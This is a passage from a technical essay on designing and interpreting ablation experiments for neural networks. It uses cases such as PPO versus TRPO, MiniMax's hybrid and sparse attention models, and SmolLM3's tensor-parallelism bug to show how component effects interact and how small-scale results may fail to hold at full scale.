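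Adding a component to a baseline and removing it from the finished recipe gave different results in a large experiment on reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a language model attempts problems and the training program strengthens whatever led to good answers. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics. They fitted an S-shaped curve to its success rate as computation increased, and used the curve to estimate the ceiling on that rate. One candidate change was to compute the network's final layer in 32-bit precision. The software that generates answers and the software that trains on them compute slightly different probabilities, and the extra precision reduces the mismatch. This change raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 when added to the baseline, but removing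 it from the finished recipe made little difference. A new loss function also raised the ceiling by a large margin when added to the baseline, but putting the old one back into the finished recipe mostly slowed learning down.

Redundant parts would produce this pattern. Perhaps either change alone is enough to keep training steady, but the leave-one-out runs can't confirm that because each kept the other change in place. A run with neither change would have helped test this. The results may also disagree partly because of training length, since the first tests of each change typically ran for about 4,000 GPU hours and the leave-one-out runs for 16,000.

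Khatri and colleagues kept the extra precision anyway. Removing it from a larger mixture-of-experts model hurt performance, which is a good reason to keep a part that adds little compute. On the 8-billion-parameter model, however, most of the leave-one-out versions reached similar ceilings, and three repeats of the full recipe put the margin of error at 0.02.

### One number for each part

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, gives each part a single figure. It is the part's average contribution over all the orders in which one could add the parts. For part i out of k parts,

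φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (k − |S| − 1)! / k! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other parts, and |S| is the number of parts in it.

With two parts, there are only two orders to average over. A redundant part contributes 8 points if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, for an average of 4.5. A complementary part contributes 0 if it comes first and 9 if it comes second, which also averages 4.5. So every part in the table has a Shapley value of 4.5.

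The Shapley values add up to the total gain of 9, so they are useful for dividing credit, but they are a poor guide to what to build. A developer who wants a simpler system would lose 1 point by dropping one of the redundant parts, but all 9 by dropping one of the complementary parts. Anyone who has calculated the Shapley values already has all four scores and should publish them.

### Testing combinations

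In a full factorial design, researchers train a version of the system with each combination of the parts. If each of k parts is either present or absent, that takes 2ᵏ runs. Paxton's 16 versions of a speech system followed this design, with four parts.

Such a design needs fewer runs than testing each part separately. Five parts have 32 combinations, and each part is present in 16 of them and absent from the other 16. Comparing the two halves gives the part's average effect with 16 runs on each side, the number needed to detect a half-point gain in the previous section's example. Testing the five parts one at a time with the same precision would take 16 runs of the baseline and 16 of each change, or 96 in all. Detecting an interaction takes four times as many runs as detecting an average effect of the same size. Average effects alone don't show how a part's effect depends on the other parts,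 and neither do Shapley values, which equal the average effects when there are only two parts.

Each added part doubles the number of runs needed to test every combination. Ten parts need 1,024 runs, according to MathWorks' software guide *Fractional Factorial Designs*. If each run took 300 GPU hours, as Hugging Face's smallest ablations did, the total would be 307,200 GPU hours, more than the main training run of SmolLM3 used.

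A fractional factorial design runs only a chosen subset of the combinations. The price is that some effects become impossible to tell apart, or confounded. For example, suppose that A and B are the complementary parts from the table and that a third part, C, does nothing. Half of the full design consists of four runs: A alone, B alone, C alone, and all three together. Their scores are 60, 60, 60 and 69. The estimated effect of C is the average of the two runs that contain it minus the average of the two that don't:

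(60 + 69)/2 − (60 + 60)/2 = 4.5.

The same calculation gives 4.5 for A and 4.5 for B, so the useless part, C, looks as good as the useful ones. In these four runs, C is present exactly when A and B are both present or both absent, so its effect is indistinguishable from the interaction of A and B. If A and B were the redundant parts instead, C would seem to lower the score by 3.5 points.

Running a smaller fraction of the possible combinations makes it harder to separate the parts' effects. A design from MathWorks tests seven parts in eight runs, a sixteenth of the full 128, but mixes the effect of every part with interactions between pairs of others. The textbook chapter *Fractional factorial designs* describes an experiment on springs that tested five manufacturing settings in 16 runs, half of the full 32. Its design mixes the effect of each setting only with interactions among at least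 three others, which are usually small. It still cannot distinguish an interaction between heating temperature and heating time from one between transfer time and hold-down time.

Fractional factorial designs rely on an assumption engineers call the sparsity of effects. According to ReliaWiki's *Two Level Fractional Factorial Designs*, a few single factors and simple interactions usually determine the outcome, and complicated interactions hardly matter. It is uncertain how well this holds for neural networks, so a fractional design is better for picking out promising changes than for measuring how much each one contributes. A full factorial design can then test the few changes selected.

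### Adopting changes one after another

Many developers test a change, adopt it if it helps, and test the next one on top of it, as Hugging Face did for parts of SmolLM3. This takes only k + 1 runs for k changes, and the individual gains add up exactly to the total gain.

The split between the rows, however, depends on the order of the changes. Whichever redundant part comes first gets 8 points and the other gets 1. Muon and the modified weight decay might have received different shares of the credit in *IMU-1*'s table of training losses if the developers had changed the weight decay first. If two parts are complementary, the developers may reject the first before trying the second, in which case the table won't show the gain from combining them.

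Developers can check for interactions with little extra compute by finishing with a round of leave-one-out runs, as Khatri and colleagues did. If a part's effect in these runs differs clearly from its effect when the developers adopted it, something they added later interacts with it. They can then identify that addition by training the system with both the part and a suspected addition, with each alone, and with neither.

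### How the gains behind language models combine

Researchers who estimate algorithmic progress often assume that gains multiply. If one change halves the computation needed to reach a given performance and another cuts it to a third, the two together should cut it to a sixth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested this assumption on some of the changes that made current language models efficient.

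One study started from a modern Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with its predecessor, trying at least three learning rates for each version. It compared how much computation each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them reached. Rescaling the signal before each block of the network instead of after it reduced the computation needed by a factor of 1.87. The factor was 1.44 for a newer way of representing the positions of tokens and 1.17 for a newer activation function (the nonlinear step inside a layer). The choice of learning-rate schedule made less than 5 percent difference.

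According to the separate estimates, these four changes should together give a gain of 3.55. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" Transformer with all four reversed, and measured a gain of only 1.33 for the modern Transformer over it. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the type of network that dominated language modelling before 2017, which reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. The measured gain over the LSTM was 7.9, but the product of the separate gains was 21.7.

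The same four changes account for both shortfalls, so the two are not independent evidence. The figure of 21.7 is 3.55 multiplied by about 6.1, the gain from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer. Replacing 3.55 with the measured 1.33 gives 8.1, close to the measured 7.9.

The gains that Gundlach and colleagues call sub-multiplicative suggest that the components complement each other, although the term sounds like redundancy. Their separate estimates are leave-one-out effects, and the product of these effects exceeds the joint gain. For redundant parts, leave-one-out effects fall short of the joint gain, as with 1 + 1 against 9 in the table above. The paper also explains the result by complementarity, with the analogy of a modern car that has a Model T engine and might run worse than the original Model T because nothing else in the car fits the engine. If Gundlach and colleagues had added the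 modern components one at a time to the Retro Transformer, the product of the separate gains would probably have been lower than the joint gain.

The size of the discrepancy depends on the method. The joint gain of 1.33 comes from curves fitted across many model sizes. When Gundlach and colleagues used individual training curves, which is closer to how they measured the separate gains, they got 2.7, closing most of the gap to 3.55. But the same method reduced the gain over the LSTM to 5.9, even further from 21.7. These results support a warning against multiplying ablation gains, but they don't establish a standard discount for correcting the product.

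### When a gain depends on the amount of computation

A component can also interact with the size of the training run. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3, but 29-fold at the stricter target of 4.4. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, and fitted

L − 1.9 = A · C^α,

where C is the computation and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can get below. The exponent α was −0.093 for the modern Transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer improves faster with every increase in computation. For the Retro Transformer α was −0.089, nearly the same as for the modern one. The four later changes therefore seem to be worth about as much at one size as at another, at least among such small models.

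From these curves they extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations, their figure for a large training run in 2023. That is roughly 100,000 times the computation in their experiments. They estimate a total gain over the LSTM of 3,360, made up of three factors:

- 352 from replacing the LSTM with a Transformer;
- 3.7 from balancing model size and data according to the Chinchilla rule, which they calculated from published formulas;
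- 2.6 from everything else.

The first two factors grow with computation and make up 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. Other researchers had earlier estimated, from hundreds of historical models, that efficiency improved 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023.

The total is very uncertain. It would be 485 if the difference between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller and 35,860 if it were 25 percent larger, even with both curves still matching the measured losses at 10¹⁶ operations. The conference abstract by Gundlach and colleagues gives 6,930 for the same period, about twice the revised figure. LSTMs might also do better with more tuning, since researchers have spent years finding good settings for large Transformers and very little time on large LSTMs. But the gap grew from 7.9 to 29 within the range of the experiments, so that growth doesn't depend on extrapolation.

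Critics have focused on mixture-of-experts models. Gundlach and colleagues did not train any, but took a constant gain of 2 over ordinary networks from earlier papers. That gain makes up most of the 2.6 for "everything else". *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that 3 may be closer, after a commenter pointed to refinements in DeepSeek-V3.

A stronger objection is that the gain isn't constant. In *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Tian, Chen and colleagues at the Chinese company Ant Group trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters and found that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grows with computation. They first worked out good learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of data for each type of network. Tuning each type separately matters because, for the same total computation, the best mixture-of-experts model does less computation per token and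 trains on more text than the best ordinary one. Their formula predicted a more than sevenfold gain at 10²² operations. To check it, they used the same trillion tokens to train an ordinary model with 6.1 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters on each token. The mixture-of-experts model did slightly better with about a seventh of the computation.

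*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues from this that Gundlach and colleagues understated their own thesis. The arithmetic supports this, since replacing 2 with 7 raises the total from 3,360 to about 12,000 and the share that depends on scale from 88 to 97 percent. But the calculation multiplies a gain measured against one baseline by gains measured against others, a step that the Retro Transformer experiment calls into question.

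### PPO, TRPO and the details in the code

An older case from reinforcement learning has all four scores for two interacting changes. In 2015 researchers introduced TRPO, an algorithm for training agents such as simulated robots. It limits how far each update can move the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. PPO, a simpler alternative, followed in 2017. It takes the ratio of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, and clips that ratio so that the agent gains nothing from moving it outside a narrow range. PPO scored higher than TRPO, and the usual explanation was the clipping.

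Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* that the standard PPO program contained nine refinements that the PPO paper barely mentioned or left out, and that the TRPO baseline lacked. Three of these were rescaling the rewards, lowering the learning rate over time and choosing the network's starting values in a special way. The researchers had enough compute to run a full factorial design on only four of the nine, with a search over learning rates and five seeds for each of the 16 combinations. The three refinements named above each had a large effect, and PPO needed them to reach its best scores.

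They then tested each algorithm with and without the refinements, training at least 80 agents for each score. The last row of the table applies the interaction formula to their results.

| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with refinements | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without refinements | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with refinements | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
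| Interaction | +298 | −52 | −312 |

The original comparison was between the first and fourth rows. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, PPO led by 470 points. Switching algorithms accounts for 99 of those points if it is done before adding the refinements and 47 if it is done after, so the refinements explain most of the lead in either order.

On the other two robots, the order changes the conclusion. On Walker2d, where PPO led TRPO by 501 points, switching algorithms before adding the refinements lowers the score by 56 points, but switching afterward raises it by 242, nearly half of the lead. On Humanoid, switching first raises the score by 88 points and switching last lowers it by 224, because TRPO with the refinements was the highest-scoring of the four versions. The published error margins imply that the interactions on Walker2d and Humanoid are real, while the one on Hopper could easily be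 zero.

Engstrom and colleagues concluded that the refinements mattered more than the choice of algorithm. On every robot, the largest effect of the refinements was indeed greater than the largest effect of the algorithm, but the Humanoid scores do not fit their claim that the algorithm had no significant effect. The comparison there was also somewhat uneven, because they searched for the best combination of refinements for TRPO and added one of their own, while PPO used the refinements as published.

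Later work found some support for PPO's clipping. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) implemented more than 50 design choices in a single program and trained over 250,000 agents. Testing every combination was infeasible, and agents with all their settings drawn at random learned almost nothing. So they grouped the choices they expected to interact, varied each group at random, and kept the rest at settings known to work. They judged each option by the 95th percentile of scores among agents that used it, which is roughly what a developer would get by choosing that option and making 20 attempts at tuning the rest of its group. PPO's clipped loss performed best on four of five tasks. The study did not test TRPO, so it provides no evidence about PPO's lead over TRPO. Clipping the agent's value estimates in a similar way, one of the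 nine refinements, made performance worse.

In *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025) offered a different explanation of why PPO and TRPO beat the basic algorithm they build on. All three train a second network to estimate how much reward the agent can expect, but common implementations of PPO and TRPO update that network many more times between rounds of data collection. When Wang and colleagues gave the basic algorithm more of these updates and changed nothing else, it matched or beat PPO on the standard robot tasks. They suggest that clipping helps because it limits how much the policy changes while the second network catches up. Engstrom and colleagues could not have found this, because they trained that network for ten passes in every version they compared.

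## Judging whether a small-scale result will hold in the full training run

The full-size training run normally happens once, with one of the options, so nobody sees how the rejected option would have done. Any claim that a small-scale result will hold at full size is therefore an extrapolation. How far to trust it depends on what the small runs left out and whether the effect grew or shrank as the runs got larger.

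### Fewer tokens or a smaller model

Developers can shrink a test by training the intended model on less text or by training a smaller model. Hugging Face did both for SmolLM3. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. By that estimate, each ablation on the full 3-billion-parameter model used about 110 times less computation than the main run, and each 1-billion-parameter run used about 730 times less. Testing everything at the intended size takes too much computation for the largest models. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters, with 32 billion active for any one token. Its developers ran some of their ablations on a model with 3 billion parameters, 0.5 billion of them active.

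A short run of the intended model keeps its layout but misses whatever takes time to appear, such as some abilities or the effects of reading the same text several times. A smaller model can train long enough to show some of these effects, but shrinking a model also changes the design being tested. Suppose a design uses full attention, the standard kind that lets each token draw on all earlier ones, in only every fourth layer. A 40-layer model then has ten such layers and an 8-layer proxy has two, which may be too few even though the ratio is the same. In *MiniMax-01* (2025), the technical report on a language model from the Chinese company MiniMax, shallow models needed substantially more full-attention layers to do as well as deep ones.

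Neither method tests abilities that small or briefly trained models lack. If a model solves almost no multi-step reasoning problems, a change that damages such reasoning will barely lower its score.

### Fitting a curve and predicting a larger run

A test at one size gives no hint of whether the effect grows or shrinks with size. Developers can find out by training each design at several sizes, fitting a curve to the results, and using it to predict a larger run. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, did this for a transformer with full attention in every layer and for six hybrids, in which half of the attention layers are of a cheaper kind. In three of the hybrids, the cheaper layers use sliding-window attention, which lets a token draw only on the nearest 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens. In the other three, they carry a compressed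 summary of the earlier text, much as Mamba2 does. The procedure had four steps:

1. They trained every design at four sizes, from 15 to 104 million parameters (not counting those that represent the vocabulary), with six amounts of text from 100 to 1,000 tokens per parameter.
2. For each design, they fitted L(N, D) = aN^(−α) + bD^(−β) to the results at the three smaller sizes, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens.
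3. They used the formula to predict the results at the fourth size, which they had held out of the fit.
4. They trained two of the designs at 477 million parameters and compared the results with the predictions.

The third step is essential because a formula with four adjustable numbers can match the points it was fitted to and still predict poorly beyond them. Here the predictions matched the held-out runs well.

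The ordinary loss curves of all seven designs nearly coincided. Qiao and colleagues also fitted the formula to a measure of long-context ability, a form of perplexity that focuses on tokens whose prediction depends on distant text. The designs differed a lot on that measure early in training, with the 2,048-token window clearly the worst, but the gaps shrank as training went on. A developer who stopped early would have rejected that window for a weakness that was mostly slow learning.

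The forecast that the gaps nearly disappear is less certain. The held-out size was only 1.6 times the largest size in the fit. The 477-million-parameter check covered a bigger jump, but only for full attention and the 128-token window at 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. The formula also has no constant term, so every curve heads towards zero as N and D grow. It therefore assumes that the designs converge in the long run and can't represent a permanent disadvantage.

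To choose the size of its model, MiniMax trained networks with 44 million to 1.2 billion active parameters and fitted standard formulas to their losses. The formulas became less reliable when used to predict the loss of a network with 9.3 billion. *MiniMax-01* therefore adds a term that depends on the product of model size and data, and uses the new formula to settle on 45.9 billion active parameters. This still requires extrapolating to about five times the size at which the first formulas had become less reliable.

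Predicting which of two designs will perform better is harder than predicting how well either will perform. A forecast that may be off by 1 percent is accurate enough for planning a budget, but two such forecasts can't show which design is better when the designs differ by half a percent, unless both forecasts err in the same direction.

### When the curves cross

A design that loses in a small test can win in a large run if its loss falls faster with computation. Take two invented designs and let x be the computation relative to the test. Their reducible losses, the part of the loss above the floor that no model can get below, are

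first design: 2.0 · x^(−0.05)
second design: 2.2 · x^(−0.07).

They are equal when x^0.02 = 1.1, which gives x = 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117.

| Computation relative to the test | First design | Second design | Second compared with first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.52 | 3.04 | 21% worse |
| 0.1 | 2.24 | 2.58 | 15% worse |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.20 | 10% worse |
| 10 | 1.78 | 1.87 | 5% worse |
| 100 | 1.589 | 1.594 | 0.3% worse |
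| 1,000 | 1.42 | 1.36 | 4% better |

Hugging Face's rule for SmolLM3 was that a change that hurts at small scale can confidently be ruled out at large scale, while a change that helps needs a long enough test before anyone relies on it. If these curves described a real choice, the rule would have narrowly worked for the company's 3-billion-parameter ablations, because the main run used 110 times their computation, slightly short of where the curves cross. The rule would have failed for the 1-billion-parameter ablations. The main run used 730 times their computation, and at that scale the rejected design would have finished with a reducible loss almost 4 percent lower than the chosen one.

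Two even smaller tests would have given a warning, since the disadvantage falls from 21 to 15 to 10 percent as computation increases, but they would not have located the crossing precisely. If the second exponent were 0.065 instead of 0.07, the curves would cross at 575 times the test's computation, and if it were 0.075, they would cross at 45 times. A wrong choice near the crossing matters little, because at 100 times the test's computation the two losses differ by 0.005, less than the typical difference between seeds.

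Real designs do differ in how fast they improve, as the Transformer's growing lead over the LSTM showed. Qiao and colleagues found an exception to Hugging Face's rule. Their hybrid with a 128-token window alternates window layers and full-attention layers, and they compared it with a version that has three window layers for every full-attention layer. The ordinary loss was almost the same. On the long-context measure, the three-to-one version was worse at small sizes, but the gap closed as the models grew. This is probably because the smallest model is based on a 10-layer design, so the three-to-one version has only two or three full-attention layers at that size. Shallow proxies are misleading for the same reason. The three-to-one version did not overtake the alternating one, but it only had to match it, because it uses less computation.

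So the rule is stronger than the evidence supports. It is still a reasonable way to save compute, because most changes that hurt in a small run probably hurt in the full run too, and because wrongly accepting a change can spoil the whole full run, while wrongly rejecting one only forgoes an improvement. But when a rejected change would have brought a large saving, it is worth testing at a second size to see whether the disadvantage shrinks.

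### MiniMax's hybrid attention

MiniMax has changed its mind about attention twice, and its reports show how a careful series of small tests can miss a problem. The company wanted to process very long texts. With full attention, doubling the length of a text quadruples the work of attention. Lightning attention avoids this by keeping a running summary S, a matrix of fixed size. For each new token, the network computes two vectors, k and v, and updates the summary:

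Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ.

Lightning attention does the same amount of work per token however long the text is, but its fixed-size summary of the text can't preserve every detail. Models with only lightning attention did about as well as ordinary transformers on most benchmarks but were poor at finding a fact planted in a long text. MiniMax therefore put full attention back into every eighth layer. With 3 billion parameters, this hybrid scored 98.0 on the planted-fact test, while hybrids that used sliding windows instead of lightning attention scored between 41 and 58.

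The company then checked how the hybrid scaled, with models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens. *MiniMax-01* gives the fitted losses as

full attention: 3.7087 · C^(−0.0798)
hybrid: 3.4797 · C^(−0.0763).

The hybrid has the lower loss in the experiments, but full attention's loss falls slightly faster as compute increases, so these curves cross too. Judging by the model sizes in the accompanying formulas, C is in petaflop/s-days (one is about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations). On that reading, the curves cross at roughly 80 million petaflop/s-days, far beyond the 36,000 or so that training the final model took. The hybrid's predicted advantage shrinks from about 5 percent in the largest experiments to under 3 percent in the final run.

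The crossing point, however, depends on a difference of only 0.0035 between the exponents. If that difference were twice as large and the coefficients stayed the same, full attention would take the lead at about 9,000 petaflop/s-days, before the end of the final run. Because compute was limited, all the experiments used one learning-rate setting, which probably suited some sizes better than others and could easily have shifted an exponent by 0.0035.

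A larger comparison followed between two mixture-of-experts models, each with 28 billion parameters (5 billion active) and trained on a trillion tokens. The hybrid scored higher on six of eight benchmarks, including BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, where it got 32.2 against 28.2. MiniMax adopted the hybrid design for Text-01, released in January 2025, which has 456 billion parameters and was trained on 11.4 trillion tokens. Training Text-01 took about 100 times the computation of the 28-billion-parameter comparison.

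In October 2025 the company went back to full attention with a later model, M2. To explain the change, MiniMax (2025) wrote that its small hybrids had looked as good as full attention on the leaderboards of the time, but that larger hybrids had clear deficits in complex multi-hop reasoning. Multi-hop tasks require a model to find several facts and combine them, often using one to work out where to look for the next. The company gave no scores for these deficits, so outsiders can't judge their size.

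The earlier tests were unlikely to reveal such a weakness. In the 28-billion-parameter comparison, both models solved under 7 percent of the competition problems in MATH and under 20 percent of the problems in GSM8K. The hybrid was ahead on BBH, which does test reasoning, but not the kind in which the weakness appeared. Better curve fitting would not have helped, because a curve can only extrapolate the measure it was fitted to.

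Once MiniMax knew about the weakness, it developed proxy metrics, which take little compute to measure and are meant to predict performance on the harder tasks. It then improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on these metrics. But the company didn't know whether the metrics would still predict performance at an even larger scale, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses. It also had practical reasons for the change, such as immature software for the kinds of attention that use less compute.

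### Sliding windows in M2

M2 has 229.9 billion parameters, 9.8 billion of them active, and was trained on 29.2 trillion tokens. MiniMax tried many hybrids with sliding-window attention before choosing full attention. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) compares full attention with one of these hybrids before any fine-tuning, on benchmarks that include RULER and MTOB. RULER consists of artificial tasks on long texts, such as finding the most common words in a list. MTOB tests whether a model can translate Kalamang, a little-known language, using reference material in the prompt.

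| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| RULER, common words, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, common words, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| RULER, several planted facts, 128,000 tokens | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| MTOB, Kalamang to English | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| MTOB, English to Kalamang | 44.8 | 27.2 |

A developer who saw only the first three rows would conclude that the windows cost nothing.

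The results were more mixed after fine-tuning, with full attention ahead on seven of twelve benchmarks, the hybrid ahead on four, and a tie on one. In simulated customer service for a telecoms company, full attention scored 32.5 and the hybrid 21.0, but in the retail version of the same test the hybrid led by 67.5 to 62.3. The results have no error bars, and a difference of a few points on one benchmark means little. According to the report, the hybrid was significantly worse on tasks longer than 32,000 tokens and about equal on shorter ones. This fits the results before fine-tuning, where the gap on RULER appeared between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens.

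The comparison may have put windowed attention at a disadvantage, because MiniMax did not train these hybrids from scratch. It took a model trained with full attention, changed the attention, and continued training for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. The company's explanation of the failure suggests that this hurt the result. Some attention heads learn early in training to fetch information from far back in the text, and MiniMax found that continued training could hardly adjust these patterns. A head that has learned to fetch information from 50,000 tokens back is of little use when limited to a short window. A hybrid trained from scratch could have developed those heads in the layers that keep full attention.

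The from-scratch hybrids of Qiao and colleagues give this some support. At 0.66 billion parameters, the hybrid with a 128-token window scored 46.1 on RULER at 16,000 tokens, close to full attention's 47.2. When the usual position encoding was also removed from the full-attention layers, the hybrid scored 52.9 and beat full attention at 32,000 tokens as well. But these models are much smaller than M2, the texts are shorter than those on which M2's hybrids failed, and small hybrids had also looked fine before Text-01. M2's results are therefore strong evidence against converting a trained model to sliding windows, but much weaker evidence about a large hybrid trained with them from the start.

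### Sparse attention in M3

MiniMax gave up full attention again in 2026 with M3. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the replacement. A small added component scores all earlier tokens, ranks blocks of 128 tokens by their best-scoring token, and selects 16 blocks. The attention heads then use only the tokens in those blocks, at most 2,048. Unlike a sliding window, the selection can include any earlier part of the text. For a text of a million tokens, this cuts attention computation by a factor of 28.

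This time the company tested both routes. It trained three versions of a model with 109 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active, on 3 trillion tokens each. One used full attention throughout. Another switched to sparse attention after a warm-up of 40 billion tokens. The third used full attention for 2.6 trillion tokens before switching to sparse attention.

| Benchmark | Full attention | Sparse from the start | Converted to sparse |
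|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
| BBH | 67.7 | 66.6 | 66.1 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 77.7 | 73.7 |
| RULER, 8,000 tokens | 79.8 | 84.2 | 77.2 |
| RULER, 32,000 tokens | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 |

The model trained with sparse attention from the start had a loss curve almost indistinguishable from that of the model with full attention. It beat full attention on 24 of the 30 benchmarks in the full comparison. It also beat the converted version on 24, so conversion does seem to hurt performance. But each version had only one run, and many of the benchmarks test similar skills, so these results are weaker evidence than 24 independent wins would be.

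The converted version still performed about as well as full attention, even on long texts. After further training on such texts, it scored 72.1 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, against 72.0 for full attention. M2's converted hybrid did far worse at that length. Perhaps conversion is less harmful here because the heads that retrieve distant information still have access to it. In a pilot model with 10 billion parameters, Lai and colleagues also replaced the selected blocks with a fixed window of the same size plus the first block of the text. The window gave a higher perplexity on agent tasks throughout training, which suggests that the window itself hurts performance. But the pilot had no full-attention layers, whereas M2's hybrids kept some.

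The evidence that the small-scale result will hold in the full training run is better for M3 than it was for Text-01. According to MiniMax, M3 has about 428 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, so it is roughly four times the size of the test model. Text-01 had nine times as many active parameters as the model in its main comparison. If M3 was trained on as much text as M2, its training used about 37 times as much computation as the test, compared with about 100 times for Text-01.

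The published tests provide less evidence about multi-hop reasoning, the weakness the company had failed to anticipate before. The closest test is a RULER task in which the model follows a chain of variable assignments through a long text. Full attention scored 97.8 and the converted version 96.8, both near the maximum, so the task may be too easy to reveal a deficit. Both sparse versions were also slightly behind on BBH. Lai and colleagues mention a remaining gap in retrieval from long contexts.

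One of their pilot results did not hold in a later experiment. The selecting component can't learn from the ordinary loss, because choosing blocks is a yes-or-no decision with no gradient. One remedy trains it to imitate the main attention. Another lets it contribute to the layer's output, so the ordinary loss reaches it. In the 10-billion-parameter pilot, imitation alone weakened the model on short texts, and using both remedies worked best. In the later experiment, leaving out the contribution to the output made no consistent difference. MMLU was 67.3 without it and 66.4 with it, while GSM8K was 76.4 without it and 77.6 with it. M3's design therefore omits it, a choice the pilot alone would have ruled out.

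Size may have had nothing to do with this other apparent exception to Hugging Face's rule. Between the two experiments, Lai and colleagues had introduced the warm-up with full attention, and they think the contribution to the output had mainly helped the component to get started. If they are right, the two remedies are redundant with each other, and the result changed because they interact. Before attributing a reversal to scale, a developer should check what else changed between the experiments.

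### SmolLM3's restart

A full run can also disappoint because of a fault in the training setup that the ablations could not reveal. Within hours of SmolLM3's main run starting, the training speed collapsed. One cause was the program that feeds text to the network, which built an index that grew with the planned number of training steps. The ablations had been too short to show the problem. When Hugging Face cut the number of steps from 3.2 million to 32,000, the slowdowns became much smaller.

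After the team replaced that program, training ran smoothly and the loss kept falling. But at about a trillion tokens, SmolLM3 scored lower on benchmarks than SmolLM2, the company's previous model, had at the same point in its training. SmolLM2 had only 1.7 billion parameters and a worse data mixture, so SmolLM3 should have scored higher.

The cause was a bug in the code for tensor parallelism, a technique that splits each layer across several chips when a model is too large for one. Each copy of SmolLM3 needed two chips. The code gave both chips the same random seed, so the two parts of a layer started from correlated random values when they should have been independent. The model still learned, but less efficiently.

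The 1-billion-parameter ablations could not have exposed this bug. The smaller model fitted on a single chip, so those runs never used the faulty code. The 3-billion-parameter ablations did use it, and the team saw nothing wrong with their results. An ablation measures a difference, and a fault that affects both arms equally cancels out. If the bug adds b to every loss, then

(L₀ + b) − (L₁ + b) = L₀ − L₁.

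The comparison between the two models is correct only if the bug harms both equally, and even then both perform worse than they should. If the bug interacted with one of the changes being tested, the ablation would also have given the wrong result for that change.

Developers need a reference from outside the experiment to notice a shared fault. For SmolLM3, they used the intermediate versions of SmolLM2 that Hugging Face had saved during training. A curve fitted to the single-chip runs could also have worked, by predicting how well the 3-billion-parameter model should perform, but one fitted to runs with the bug would have predicted the disappointing result and so would not have revealed the bug.

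The team had already tested the changes to architecture and data in earlier ablations, which left tensor parallelism as one of the few differences from SmolLM2 that could explain the problem. The team trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with SmolLM3's setup, once with tensor parallelism and once without. The version with tensor parallelism had consistently higher loss and lower benchmark scores. Giving each chip its own seed removed the difference, and the team found and fixed the bug within a day of noticing the low scores. It then restarted the main run from the beginning, because the faulty starting values had affected everything the network had learned. The same pair of runs would have exposed the bug before the launch, but nobody had thought to ablate tensor parallelism.

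## Testing the choice of training data

A developer can delete a layer from a network without replacing it, but a deleted source of text normally has to be replaced, because developers fix the length of the training run in advance. If a run covers 100 billion tokens and 20 billion of them come from scientific papers, a developer who removes the papers has to fill the gap with more text from another source or repeat text that the network has already read. If the developer shortened the run instead, the two networks would also differ in how much training they received. A data ablation therefore compares a source with whatever replaces it, and the result can change with the replacement.

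### Three sources and four mixtures

Take an invented mixture of 60 percent web pages, 20 percent code and 20 percent papers. Let w, c and p be the three shares, which always add up to 1. Suppose that the loss on a fixed validation text, which the network never trains on, is

L = 3.0w + 3.4c + 3.2p.

The last column of the table subtracts w · p from this, for the case where web pages and papers complement each other.

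| Web / code / papers | Sources simply add up | Web and papers complement each other |
|---|---|---|
| 60 / 20 / 20 (baseline) | 3.12 | 3.00 |
| 80 / 20 / 0 (web replaces papers) | 3.08 | 3.08 |
| 75 / 25 / 0 (both do, in proportion) | 3.10 | 3.10 |
| 60 / 40 / 0 (code replaces papers) | 3.16 | 3.16 |

In the middle column, the papers look harmful if web pages replace them and useful if code does. Both results are correct, because each ablation measures only the difference between two sources. For example, moving a share s of the budget from papers to code changes the loss by s · (3.4 − 3.2). In the last column, the papers are useful whichever source replaces them, even though a network trained only on papers would do worse than one trained only on web pages (a loss of 3.2 against 3.0).

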